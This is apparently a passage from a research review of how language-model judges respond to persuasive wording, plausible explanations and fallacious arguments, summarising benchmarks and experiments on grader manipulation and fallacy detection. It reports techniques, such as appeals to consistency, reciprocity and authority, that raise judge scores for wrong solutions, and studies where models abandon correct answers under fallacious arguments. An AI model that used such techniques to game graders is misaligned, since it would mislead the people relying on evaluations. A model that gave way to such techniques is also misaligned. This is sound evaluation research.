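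Both findings could be true if something else in the statements made the verdicts harsher, and admissions are a likely cause. In one example, the defendant says that her partner came at her with a bottle and that she reacted in a moment of panic, which confirms that she stabbed him. Several simulated jurors who gave harsher verdicts wrote that the defendant showed regret but had admitted the act. An admission is evidence, so giving a harsher verdict after hearing one can be good reasoning.

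Some of the lenient verdicts are also defensible. In one case, a woman had concealed a murder weapon, and a juror played by Gemini 3 Flash found her guilty until she explained that she was protecting her family from retaliation. Her fear may have moved the juror, but the threat was also a new fact relevant to her guilt. To isolate the effect of emotion, a researcher would have to give the jurors the same admissions and excuses in a flat statement and in a moving one.

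## Does a persuasive case for a wrong answer win a model's approval?

The criminal cases in JuryBench have no correct verdict, so a simulated juror who changes a verdict hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Mathematical problems do have correct answers, so a judge makes an error if it marks a wrong solution higher because of an added persuasive sentence. In experiments on questions with correct answers, persuasive sentences often raised the scores of wrong solutions, but only slightly. Plausible explanations had a much larger effect, and they worked equally well in plain or persuasive language.

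### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Can You Trick the Grader?*, 2025) took up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to college-level statistics. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each problem with a deliberate mistake in calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that the working was clear enough to follow. The researchers then added wording based on one of seven persuasion techniques, without changing the mathematics. Fourteen judges, including GPT models and open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, scored the solutions for correctness from 0 to 5.

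The table shows how the added wording changed the scores of four judges. Each figure is the average percentage change across the six benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Technique | What the added wording does | GPT-3.5 | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Suggests the judge has approved similar work before | +4.9 | +2.4 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
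| Reciprocity | Mentions the writer's effort and hopes for a fair return | +2.6 | +2.1 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Identity | Appeals to the judge's role as a logical model | +4.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Authority | Claims that an expert has checked the solution | +4.6 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −4.5 |
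| Pity | Mentions hardship and possible limitations | −1.2 | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.8 |

Appeals to consistency raised the average score in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, appeals to reciprocity in 23, and appeals to pity in only seven. Pity may have backfired because the appeal concedes that the solution may have limitations, which a judge has some reason to take seriously. Earlier experiments found a similar penalty for hedging.

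Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable, but they count any rise in the average score as a successful attack and measure the size of the effect only where the attack succeeded. GPT-4o's average scores rose in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark. Across all 42, its scores fell by about 0.7%, while GPT-3.5's rose by 2.4%. Consistency and reciprocity usually raised GPT-4o's scores, but most of the other techniques lowered them. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. For example, Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more cases than the 8B version did.

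These changes are small compared with the scores the wrong solutions received without persuasion. The four judges' averages on the six benchmarks ranged from 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5, though some of this may be fair partial credit for solutions with only one mistake. The largest increase from a single technique was about 0.3 points, which raised GPT-3.5's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19.

Combining techniques had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-14B, the only judge the researchers tested this way. Consistency and identity together raised its scores by 7.8% on average, about twice the sum of their separate effects. That pair was the strongest of the 21 possible pairs, so a typical combination would probably have a smaller effect.

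Every solution in the main experiment was wrong, so the scores can't show whether the models became worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones or more lenient toward all solutions. The experiment also didn't include a neutral sentence for comparison, like the "Thanks for reading!" that Wan and colleagues used, so some of the changes could come from adding any sentence at all.

Hwang and colleagues also ran a pairwise test, in which greater leniency could not help either side. Qwen2.5-14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, in both orders. The first set of solutions won 36.0% of the comparisons, the second set won 41.0%, and the rest were ties. After the researchers added the consistency wording to the first set, its share rose to 42.0%, while the second set's fell slightly to 40.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties, which suggests that the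 wording mattered most when the judge did not clearly favor either solution. With only 100 problems, part of this change could be due to chance.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

The solutions in that experiment always included their working, so the experiment could not show how much the working influenced the judges. Cai and colleagues varied the working in a benchmark called JUPE. They tested 14 multimodal judges, models that can process images as well as text, on questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often cause models to describe things that aren't there. One question asks which country on a line chart ended with the second-lowest income per person. Each judge was given the image, the question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. It then rated the proposed answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct.

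The main set had 180 questions. GPT-5.4 mini answered each one, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. The judges assessed each answer under four conditions:

- No explanation.
- A plain explanation, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote after receiving the answer.
- A reasoning trace, which it wrote while working out the answer.
- A persuasive explanation, which rewrote the reasoning trace using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement.

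The explanations were all 80 to 100 words long. Because the persuasive ones had to keep the evidence from the reasoning trace, comparing them with the others measures fairly directly what rhetoric adds to the same case.

Cai and colleagues also used two control conditions. Vacuous explanations described examining the image and considering relevant factors, but included nothing specific to the question. Mismatched explanations were reasoning traces from other questions in the same field. The table shows averages across the 14 judges. A lower criterion (c) means the judges accept more readily, and a higher d' means they discriminate better.

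| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with plain explanations, 13.8 with reasoning traces and 12.5 with persuasive explanations. The judges also accepted right answers more often, so they mainly became more willing to accept any answer. The average change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') was small and could be chance, although the data do not rule out a change of about 0.2 in either direction.

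The controls show that an explanation made the judges accept an answer more often only when it supported that answer. Vacuous text made them slightly stricter, and mismatched text made them reject more than half of the right answers. Plausible explanations changed confident verdicts as well as borderline ones. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer in 36% to 39% of cases with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with a vacuous one.

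Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, but the change depends on the share of answers that were wrong. If 80% had been wrong, the same rejection rates would have lowered accuracy from 49% without explanations to 41% with plain ones. If 80% had been right, accuracy would have risen from 70% to 76%. Explanations would therefore reduce accuracy most where wrong answers are common, as they are on hard problems.

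The judges might have relied on the explanations because they could not read the images well. On average, they answered only 52% of the questions correctly. Cai and colleagues paired 70 easier questions, which the judges answered with 93% accuracy, with deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive explanations still reduced the average rejection rate from 84% to about 77%, and 11 of the 14 judges rejected fewer wrong answers. The effect was about half as large as in the main set. Knowing the right answer seems to help a judge resist a plausible case for a wrong one, but it doesn't remove the effect.

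### The two judges that resisted

The effect also varied widely between judges. Among the eight open models, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points with any of the three plausible kinds of explanation. The rate fell less for four of the six proprietary models, and it rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers that came with no explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% of those that came with a plausible one. Its criterion rose by about 0.12 whether the explanation was plausible or vacuous, so extra text seems to have made it slightly stricter, largely regardless of content.

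GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with increases in d' of 0.22 to 0.50. Its d' also rose by 0.29 with vacuous explanations, which contain no information about the answer, so good use of the reasoning cannot explain all of the improvement. Luna's resistance may not extend to other images. On a separate set of 240 answers about objects in everyday scenes, its rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with plain explanations and 69.2% with persuasive ones. These drops could be due to chance, but Luna's rejection of right answers also fell, from 14.2% to 7.5% with plain explanations, as one would expect if it were applying a lower standard for accepting answers.

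Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary judges at the lowest reasoning setting available, and more reasoning might have made them more resistant to plausible explanations. In a separate test, six open models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. Plausible explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points when the models answered directly.

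### Is it the rhetoric or the case?

The more rhetorical techniques did not mislead the judges more, which suggests that rhetoric was not responsible for the effect. Cai and colleagues had three language models rate how far each explanation went beyond describing the evidence, from 1 (neutral description) to 5 (mostly rhetoric). The plain explanations and reasoning traces both averaged about 1.5, and the 41 persuasion techniques averaged between 1.8 and 3.0. Across the techniques, the correlation between these ratings and the fall in rejection of wrong answers was zero. Threats were rated the most rhetorical and reduced rejection by 15.2 points, while a technique that packs in information was rated the least rhetorical and reduced it by 14.4 points. The techniques that worked best also differed considerably from judge to judge.

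A plausible case may therefore have the effect that people usually attribute to rhetoric. Plain explanations, with no special rhetoric, had the same effect as persuasive ones. Without them, the experiment would have shown only that persuasive defenses reduced rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, which would have suggested that model judges are susceptible to rhetoric. The results from Hwang and colleagues fit this account, since their wrong solutions already scored fairly well because of their working, and the persuasive sentences added little.

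Heavier rhetoric might still have an effect, because no technique averaged more than 3.0 for rhetoric and the rewriter had to keep the evidence within about 100 words. JUPE also has no condition with rhetoric but no case, such as a bare answer followed by praise for the judge. A claim without supporting reasons can influence a judge, as the false expert notes did in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. But those notes were in the judge's instructions, which a model may weigh more heavily than the text it is judging.

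JUPE concerns images, so extending its results to written arguments is an inference. Its judges could check the explanation against the image. A judge of the bus argument usually has only the text and cannot look up the sales figures, which could make a plausible case more effective. Written arguments also run the reasons and the conclusion together, which could have the same effect. When Cai and colleagues merged the explanation and the answer into one response, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when the two were separate.

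There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. JUPE's judges had to decide only whether the answer was correct, while a judge of logical quality has to assess the reasoning and may notice a gap in it. A flawed step in a short argument may be easier to find than a misreading of a medical scan. But according to Cai and colleagues, a 2026 study by Tu, Ni and Bi of how models judge the factual accuracy of answers found that fluent reasoning can mislead even strong judges.

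### Fallacious arguments for false claims

Other researchers have tested whether models accept deliberately flawed arguments. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) set up debates between two models in LOGICOM, an early benchmark. One model, the persuader, tried to convince the other of 200 claims about controversial topics, such as whether it should be legal to declaw cats. The persuader either argued on its own or had another model rewrite its arguments to include fallacies.

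With fallacious help, the persuader convinced GPT-3.5 of 37% of the claims, compared with 29% when it argued on its own. For GPT-4, the figures were 67% and 37%. Payandeh and colleagues report that the models were 41% and 69% more likely to be persuaded by fallacies, but those increases do not follow from these averages. Having a helper does not fully explain the difference, because in a further comparison GPT-4 accepted 28% of claims with a fallacious helper but not with a logical one, and fewer than 1% the other way round.

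These topics have no agreed answers, so a model that changed its position did not necessarily move to a worse one. The fallacious helper could also invent information, and a false statistic may persuade a model that would have rejected the same argument without it.

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, dealt with the first problem by using questions with verifiable answers. Their benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 such questions and about ten fallacious arguments for a wrong answer to each. A model may adopt a wrong answer because it never knew the right one or because it accepts any confident statement, so the test has two screening steps:

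1. The model answers the question. The test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model sees the false claim without any argument for it. The test continues only if the model does not accept the claim.
3. The model then sees up to three arguments for the same false claim, each using a particular fallacy. After each argument, it answers the original question again.

The resistance score is the share of screened questions on which the model has not switched to a wrong answer after three arguments. Expressions of uncertainty count as resistance. The second step makes it less likely that any change of answer came from simply hearing the false claim.

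GPT-4's resistance to appeals to authority was 39.2% on one subset of the questions but between 71% and 79% on the other three. Llama-3.1-405B's average resistance was 29% for equivocation, which uses a word in two senses as if they were the same, and 93% for circular reasoning. Average resistance across all the fallacies rose from about 60% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model to 77% for the largest. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average, at 89%.

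Shen and colleagues attribute the changed answers to fallacious reasoning, but their arguments also contained false evidence. For each question, one model invented facts to support the wrong answer, and other models wrote arguments combining these with true facts from Wikipedia. The second step rules out the bare claim as the main cause, but not the invented facts. A model that believed those facts might have changed its answer even if the argument had been valid. As in JUPE, an effect that seems to come from how the case is argued could come from its content.

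LoFa also tests whether a model keeps its own answer in a conversation, which is a different task from rating somebody else's argument. The models it tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3) all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would abandon its answer.

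## Are fallacies harder for models to detect in persuasive text?

A judge looking for fallacies can miss one or condemn a good argument that merely resembles one. Persuasive wording could lead to either mistake. A confident tone might distract a model from a gap in the reasoning or make it suspicious of an argument that has no gap. Most of the evidence on models concerns good arguments that they wrongly condemn, and very little of it varies the wording.

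### Good arguments that resemble fallacies

Researchers usually test fallacy detectors on collections of short texts, each labelled with a type of fallacy or "none". A detector's false positive rate is the share of the "none" texts that it flags as fallacious. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) argues that this rate looks low because the "none" texts are too easy.

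Some work on detecting fallacies builds on Walton's theory of argumentation schemes. A scheme is a pattern of everyday reasoning, such as "an expert says it, so it is probably true", and each scheme has critical questions for testing arguments of that kind. For expert opinion, one question is whether the person is an expert on the subject. An argument about the climate that cites a talk-show host instead of a climatologist fails this test, which makes it a fallacious appeal to authority.

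A detector could therefore score well just by noticing that an argument relies on somebody's word, without checking whether that person is an expert. The "none" texts would expose this shortcut only if some of them cited real experts. Two annotators examined 183 "none" texts from four benchmarks and found only three good arguments that shared a pattern with one of the fallacies. In CoCoLoFa, a benchmark of comments on news articles, nearly all the other "none" texts were arguments of a different kind. In the other three benchmarks, 40% to 65% of them weren't arguments.

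Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write the missing arguments. For each fallacious comment, it wrote a good argument with the same pattern, topic and conclusion, in a similar length and tone. It wrote these from scratch, because an edited version would have kept much of the original wording, and a detector might have reacted to that. As a control, it also wrote an argument on the same topic that correctly used the pattern of a different fallacy. Applied to the bus example, the method might produce these texts:

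| Text | Example |
|---|---|
| Fallacious original | "A famous chef says the new bus raised shop sales, so it probably did." |
| Same pattern, used correctly | "The economist who audited the shops' accounts says the new bus raised sales, so it probably did." |
| Changed pattern, used correctly | "Sales rose at 90 of 100 randomly chosen shops on the bus route, so most shops on the route are probably selling more." |

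A detector that reacts to the pattern should apply the label "appeal to authority" mainly to the argument that cites the economist, while one that reacts to the topic or to machine-written prose should apply it to both new arguments about equally often.

Another model, DeepSeek, filtered out faulty items, which left 655 same-pattern and 738 changed-pattern arguments based on CoCoLoFa. The main detector was ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on CoCoLoFa's labels. They also tested three general-purpose models without further training. These models had to reply with only a label, chosen from eight fallacies and "none".

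| Detector | "None" texts flagged | Same-pattern arguments flagged | Changed-pattern arguments flagged | Extra use of the original fallacy's label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 40.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 90.4% | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 74.1% | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | not reported | 25.5 |

The last column shows how much more often the detector gave the original fallacy's label to same-pattern arguments than to changed-pattern ones. ModernBERT's labels clearly follow the pattern of reasoning. It gave the original label to about 41% of the same-pattern arguments and 0.4% of the changed-pattern ones, and it labelled 85.9% of the changed-pattern arguments with the fallacy that matched their new pattern.

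Unfamiliar text doesn't explain the result. The researchers trained and tested a version of ModernBERT on Reddit comments, and it flagged 62.0% of good arguments that shared a pattern with a fallacy, compared with 5.7% of texts labeled "none". Machine-written prose doesn't explain the result either. Annotators searched the existing benchmarks and found 13 good arguments, all written before the study, that shared a pattern with a fallacy. The CoCoLoFa detector flagged seven of them, compared with 21 of 110 arguments that used none of the fallacies' patterns.

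To check whether Gemini had written bad arguments, which would justify the detectors' flags, three further annotators judged 72 of the new same-pattern arguments. They confirmed 67 as good. ModernBERT still flagged 57% of the confirmed CoCoLoFa items as fallacious.

The changed-pattern arguments are less reliable. Annotators confirmed only 31 of 40 as good, and Gemini was prompted to check that a reader would recognize the new pattern. That probably made the pattern unusually conspicuous, which may be why detectors flagged these arguments even more often than the same-pattern ones. The 85.9% figure could therefore be lower for ordinary arguments. This problem doesn't explain why ModernBERT so often gave the same-pattern arguments the original fallacy's label.

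### What this means for benchmark scores

The three general-purpose models gave very different results when asked only whether each argument committed a fallacy, yes or no. All three flagged the same-pattern arguments *less* often than the benchmark's own "none" texts, by 7.7 percentage points for Sonnet 5, 25.6 for Qwen3.6-27B and 33.2 for Haiku 4.5. A likely reason is that many "none" texts are weak without matching any of the eight listed fallacies. A model that has to pick a label will call such a text "none", but may well answer "yes" when asked whether it contains any fallacy.

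The study shows that when a model names a fallacy, the name depends heavily on the argument's pattern. But model judges rarely have to choose from a list of eight fallacies, and the yes/no question is closer to their usual work, so the study doesn't show that a current model would mark down a good appeal to expert opinion. The models also worked without step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped them check whether an argument used its pattern correctly.

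Singh and colleagues probably overstate their result when they conclude that their trained ModernBERT classifier has learned which pattern an argument uses but not whether the argument uses it correctly. Testing this conclusion requires comparing how often the classifier flags real fallacies with how often it flags good arguments that use the same patterns. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) trained a similar classifier on CoCoLoFa, and it caught 87.3% of the fallacies in its test set. If ModernBERT does about as well, its ability to tell fallacies from good arguments (discriminability, or d') is about 2.1 when the good arguments are the benchmark's "none" texts and about 0.9 when they use the same patterns as the fallacies. On this rough estimate, the classifier loses more than half of its apparent ability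 but keeps some.

Earlier reports of low false positive rates on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognize good reasoning. The scores for missed fallacies don't have this problem. On fallacious CoCoLoFa comments, ModernBERT missed the fallacy more often than it misnamed it, since 77% of its errors were answers of "none".

The same caution applies to model judges that give ratings. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the logic of CoCoLoFa comments from 1 to 5.

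| Model | Average for comments without a fallacy | Average for comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 |

All three models rated the fallacy-free comments higher than the fallacious ones, but the fallacy-free comments seldom follow a fallacy's pattern, so the models could have produced much of the gap by recognizing patterns. The models also differed in strictness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fallacy-free comments only slightly higher than GPT-5.2 rated the fallacious ones, so a pass mark that suited GPT-5.2 would make Claude reject many fallacy-free comments.

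Nahar and colleagues also varied the stated author of each comment. People rated fallacious comments 3.35 on average when they were labeled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written. The models' ratings hardly changed. This is encouraging, but it concerns the label, not the wording of the comments.

### Training on matched pairs

Singh, also the first author of the benchmark study, had earlier tried to train a detector not to rely on superficial features. Detectors trained on CoCoLoFa often flagged good arguments as fallacious that contained words such as "therefore" or mentioned a doctor. One such argument was that many studies have shown exercise to be good for the heart, and therefore the writer should go to the gym more often. In earlier experiments, a citation could improve a model judge's verdict on a text, but a mention of studies seems to have made this detector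 more likely to flag an argument.

GPT-4 wrote 703 pairs, each with a good argument and a similar fallacious one. Singh added three copies of each pair to the CoCoLoFa training data for DeBERTa, another small language model. The test set had 150 good and 150 fallacious arguments, mainly from Reddit. About 60% of the good ones contained phrases, such as "experts say", that might cause a model to mistake them for fallacies. Two Llama models judged the same arguments for comparison.

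| Detector | Fallacies missed | Good arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, CoCoLoFa only | 16.0% | 64.0% |
| DeBERTa, with one copy of the pairs | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| DeBERTa, with three copies of the pairs | 4.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple question | 1.3% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "valid" or "fallacy" | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, simple question | 0.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, "valid" or "fallacy" | 1.3% | 18.7% |

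Training on three copies of the pairs reduced both kinds of error, so the detector did not simply become more lenient. Its sensitivity (d') rose from 0.64 to 2.30. The exact figures are less certain, because Singh trained each version only once and chose three copies after comparing results on this test set. On CoCoLoFa's own test set, the pairs barely changed the overall score. This fits the later finding that the dataset's "none" texts contain few good arguments that resemble fallacies.

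The Llama models' results depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. When Singh asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy, they caught almost every fallacy but also flagged 54% and 74% of the good arguments. When Singh instead had them classify each argument as "valid" or "fallacy", with a short definition of each, the share of good arguments they flagged fell to 9.3% and 18.7%. Singh suggests that models err on the side of caution unless they have explicit instructions. Asking about a fallacy may also imply that there is one to find.

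A change in the bar alone would not explain the improvement. If the 8B model had only become less ready to flag arguments, it should have started to miss roughly a fifth of the fallacies, but it missed 2%. With the better prompt, this untrained model also made fewer errors of both kinds than Singh's trained detector. (An untrained model has an advantage of its own here, because Singh collected some of the test arguments from educational websites and high-engagement Reddit posts, which it may have seen before.)

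### Are the pairs really minimal?

Singh describes the arguments in each pair as differing only in their logic, but the published examples differ in other ways too. In one pair, both arguments are about why a plant died. In the good one, the plant died because it had no sunlight for two weeks, and plants need photosynthesis to survive. In the fallacious one, the plant died shortly after the writer played rock music, so the music must have killed it.

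Lack of light is a plausible cause of death for a plant, and rock music isn't. A detector could therefore label both arguments correctly from what it knows about plants, without considering how the evidence supports the conclusion. Separating the two would take four arguments:

| | Plausible cause | Implausible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison | "Ten plants kept in the dark died and ten identical plants in the light lived, so the darkness probably killed them." | "Ten plants that heard rock music died and ten identical plants kept in silence lived, so the music probably killed them." |
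| Timing alone | "The plant died shortly after I put it in a dark cupboard, so the darkness probably killed it." | "The plant died shortly after I played rock music, so the music probably killed it." |

A careful judge may give some weight to background knowledge, which makes the cupboard argument more reasonable than the one about music and timing. But the judge should also give the music argument more credit when it rests on a controlled comparison. The two published arguments differ in both the plausibility of the cause and the kind of support, so a detector can't learn from them to tell these two factors apart.

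Another published pair has the same problem. Both arguments begin with a man who hasn't eaten for 12 hours. The good argument's conclusion is that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one's is that he must be a terrible guitar player. In both pairs, the fallacious argument also contains "must" and the good one doesn't, so a detector could learn to treat that word as a sign of a fallacy. A claim of certainty can be part of an argument's flaw, but a detector could spot the word without assessing the reasoning.

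Two pairs are too few to show what the other 701 are like. The detector's improvement on arguments from Reddit shows that it learned something useful from the pairs, but doesn't show that it learned to assess the reasoning. Some labels are also debatable, since two raters who independently judged 100 arguments from the pairs disagreed about 16.

Singh found that the few fallacies the trained detector missed included pure appeals to pity, a small hint that fallacies may be harder to detect in emotional text. One appeal urged readers to think of the poor children who would suffer if a charity program wasn't approved. But if the program would prevent that suffering, that is a relevant reason to approve it, and the detector may have been right. The human annotators disagreed about a similar appeal on behalf of families.

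### The same fallacy in emotional wording

A better test of persuasive wording would take a fallacy that a judge can recognize in plain prose and show the judge a more persuasive version. Chen and colleagues did this with emotional rewriting, but with human judges.

The study began with 200 fallacious arguments of five types, such as false cause and attacks on an opponent's character. Four language models wrote 800 emotional versions. Three people read each text, labeled it with one of the five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was.

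Readers recognized some fallacy in about 91% of the originals and 86% of the emotional versions. Naming the right fallacy became harder too. The researchers measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of the texts given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of the texts deserving a label that receive it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Average F1 across the labels fell from 0.563 for the originals to about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%. Most of this drop seems to come from readers who noticed a flaw but chose the wrong fallacy. Readers rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, so the emotional wording mostly confused them without persuading them.

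Rewrites that changed the reasoning could explain part of the fall. If a rewrite turned a false cause into a different fallacy, a reader who named the new fallacy would be marked wrong. In the earlier check, 89% of the rewrites had kept the original fallacy, and the researchers then dropped the most disruptive strategy, so this probably affected fewer than 11% of the texts in the main study. That could still matter, because the share of texts that readers called fallacious fell by only five points.

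Readers who felt fear or sadness did worst at naming fallacies, with F1 scores of 0.283 and 0.337, compared with 0.528 for those who felt enjoyment. A language model may have nothing like these reactions, so emotional wording may not confuse it in the same way. Chen and colleagues used models only to write and filter the texts. They didn't test whether models could still detect the fallacies, and left the effects of emotion on models to future work.

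### Detecting persuasion is a different task

A related experiment gave models plain and persuasive versions of the same text. For *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 machine-written persuasive texts in six languages. They had language models take texts that human annotators had labelled as persuasive and paraphrase them, make the persuasion subtler or make it stronger. In a fourth condition, models wrote new persuasive texts from short factual summaries.

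Four models then had to say whether each text was persuasive. The table shows their F1 scores on texts based on English news articles.

| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Subtler | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

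Across all the English texts, subtle rewriting lowered F1 by 20.42% on average, stronger persuasion raised it by 5.33%, and paraphrasing made almost no difference. New texts written from summaries were the easiest for the models. The pattern was the same in the other five languages.

The effect was smaller for texts from the ChangeMyView forum, but this doesn't show that the detectors were more robust there. Their performance had little room to drop, because even on the original forum texts they did no better than a detector that flagged everything. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so flagging everything would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The four detectors had F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.67 on those texts.

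Some of the drop in detection after subtle rewriting also follows from the study's design. The prompt specified persuasion that was "more subtle and harder to detect", and the rewritten text kept its "persuasive" label. If the rewriting removed much of the persuasion, a model that answered "not persuasive" may have been right. However, two annotators checked a sample of the collection's texts and agreed that nearly all of them met the criteria for persuasion.

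These results don't show whether a model would notice a fallacy in persuasive prose. A good argument can be persuasive, and a fallacy can appear in dull prose. The correct answers for the four bus arguments show the difference:

| Bus argument | Persuasion detector | Fallacy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, with comparison streets | Pass | Pass |
| Polished, with comparison streets | Flag | Pass |
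| Plain, without comparison streets | Pass | Flag |
| Polished, without comparison streets | Flag | Flag |

Fallacy labels and persuasion labels overlap in practice because some fallacies are popular persuasion techniques. But a persuasion detector should respond to rhetoric, while a fallacy detector should ignore rhetoric that leaves the reasoning unchanged. If a model stops flagging a text after someone tones down its rhetoric, it might be failing at fallacy detection but detecting persuasion correctly.

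### How much direct evidence is there?

None of these studies compared how often models notice the same fallacies in plain and persuasive wording, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether persuasive text makes fallacies harder for models to detect.

The closest result in these studies comes from non-fallacious arguments. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a public competition, has separate tasks for detecting a fallacy and naming it. Its organizers chose non-fallacious arguments that resemble a particular fallacy and supplied them in more than one wording. Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa detector on 473 of these arguments. It flagged 24.6% as fallacious in their raw form, 26.2% after a rewrite that made them understandable on their own, and 36.6% in another version whose writer knew the fallacy and scheme labels.

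Ordinary rewriting therefore made almost no difference to this detector. The larger rise is hard to interpret, because a writer who knows the label may make the resemblance to the fallacy more obvious. None of the rewrites aimed to be more persuasive, and the detector was a small trained classifier, so the result may not apply to the general-purpose models that people use as judges.

The experiments by Ji and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues varied the wording, but the judges' task wasn't to detect fallacies. Shen and colleagues varied the type of fallacy but didn't compare plain and persuasive versions of the same argument.

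It isn't clear whether persuasive writing would make fallacies harder or easier for models to detect. A model might be swayed by emotional prose and miss more fallacies, as human readers did. Or it might treat emotional prose as a sign of bad reasoning, as Singh's first detector seems to have done with "therefore" and mentions of studies. It would then catch more fallacies in persuasive text, but also wrongly flag more good arguments. The 1,000 texts from Chen and colleagues all started from fallacies, so they can't be used to measure those false alarms. That would require good arguments with the same patterns, given the same emotional rewriting.

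## Do models rate arguments higher when they agree with them?

Here, a model "agrees" with a claim if it calls the claim true when asked. A judge that already favours buses might give every version of the bus argument a high mark, with or without the comparison streets and however the writer words it. Its ratings would then depend only on the conclusion, not on the reasoning or the style. Psychologists call this belief bias and have studied it mainly with syllogisms, because the form of a syllogism determines whether it is valid.

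### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Two syllogisms adapted from Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, show the bias:

- All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
- All students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

Both arguments have the form "All A are B, and some B are C, so some A are C". The form is invalid, because the Bs that are Cs may all lie outside A. People often accept the first argument and are much less likely to accept the second. They are right to reject the second, and belief can help them find the flaw, since anyone who knows that the premises are true and the conclusion is false has a counterexample to the form. Accepting the first is a mistake, because it has the same flaw, which its true conclusion makes harder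 to notice.

Lampinen and colleagues gave syllogisms with believable or unbelievable conclusions to people and to models including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both people and models did better when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Their most common error was to call an invalid argument valid because its conclusion was believable.

The bias persisted in later models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested models on 1,280 syllogisms about simple categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. The table shows how often two models from Alibaba called an argument valid. The last column shows the difference believability made to that rate, calculated separately for valid and invalid arguments and then averaged.

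| Model and prompt | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100% | 60.9% | 32.5% | 2.0% | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 98.7% | 93.1% | 13.4% | 0% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97.3% | 60.9% | 9.2% | 2.9% | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 95.3% | 92.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.8 |

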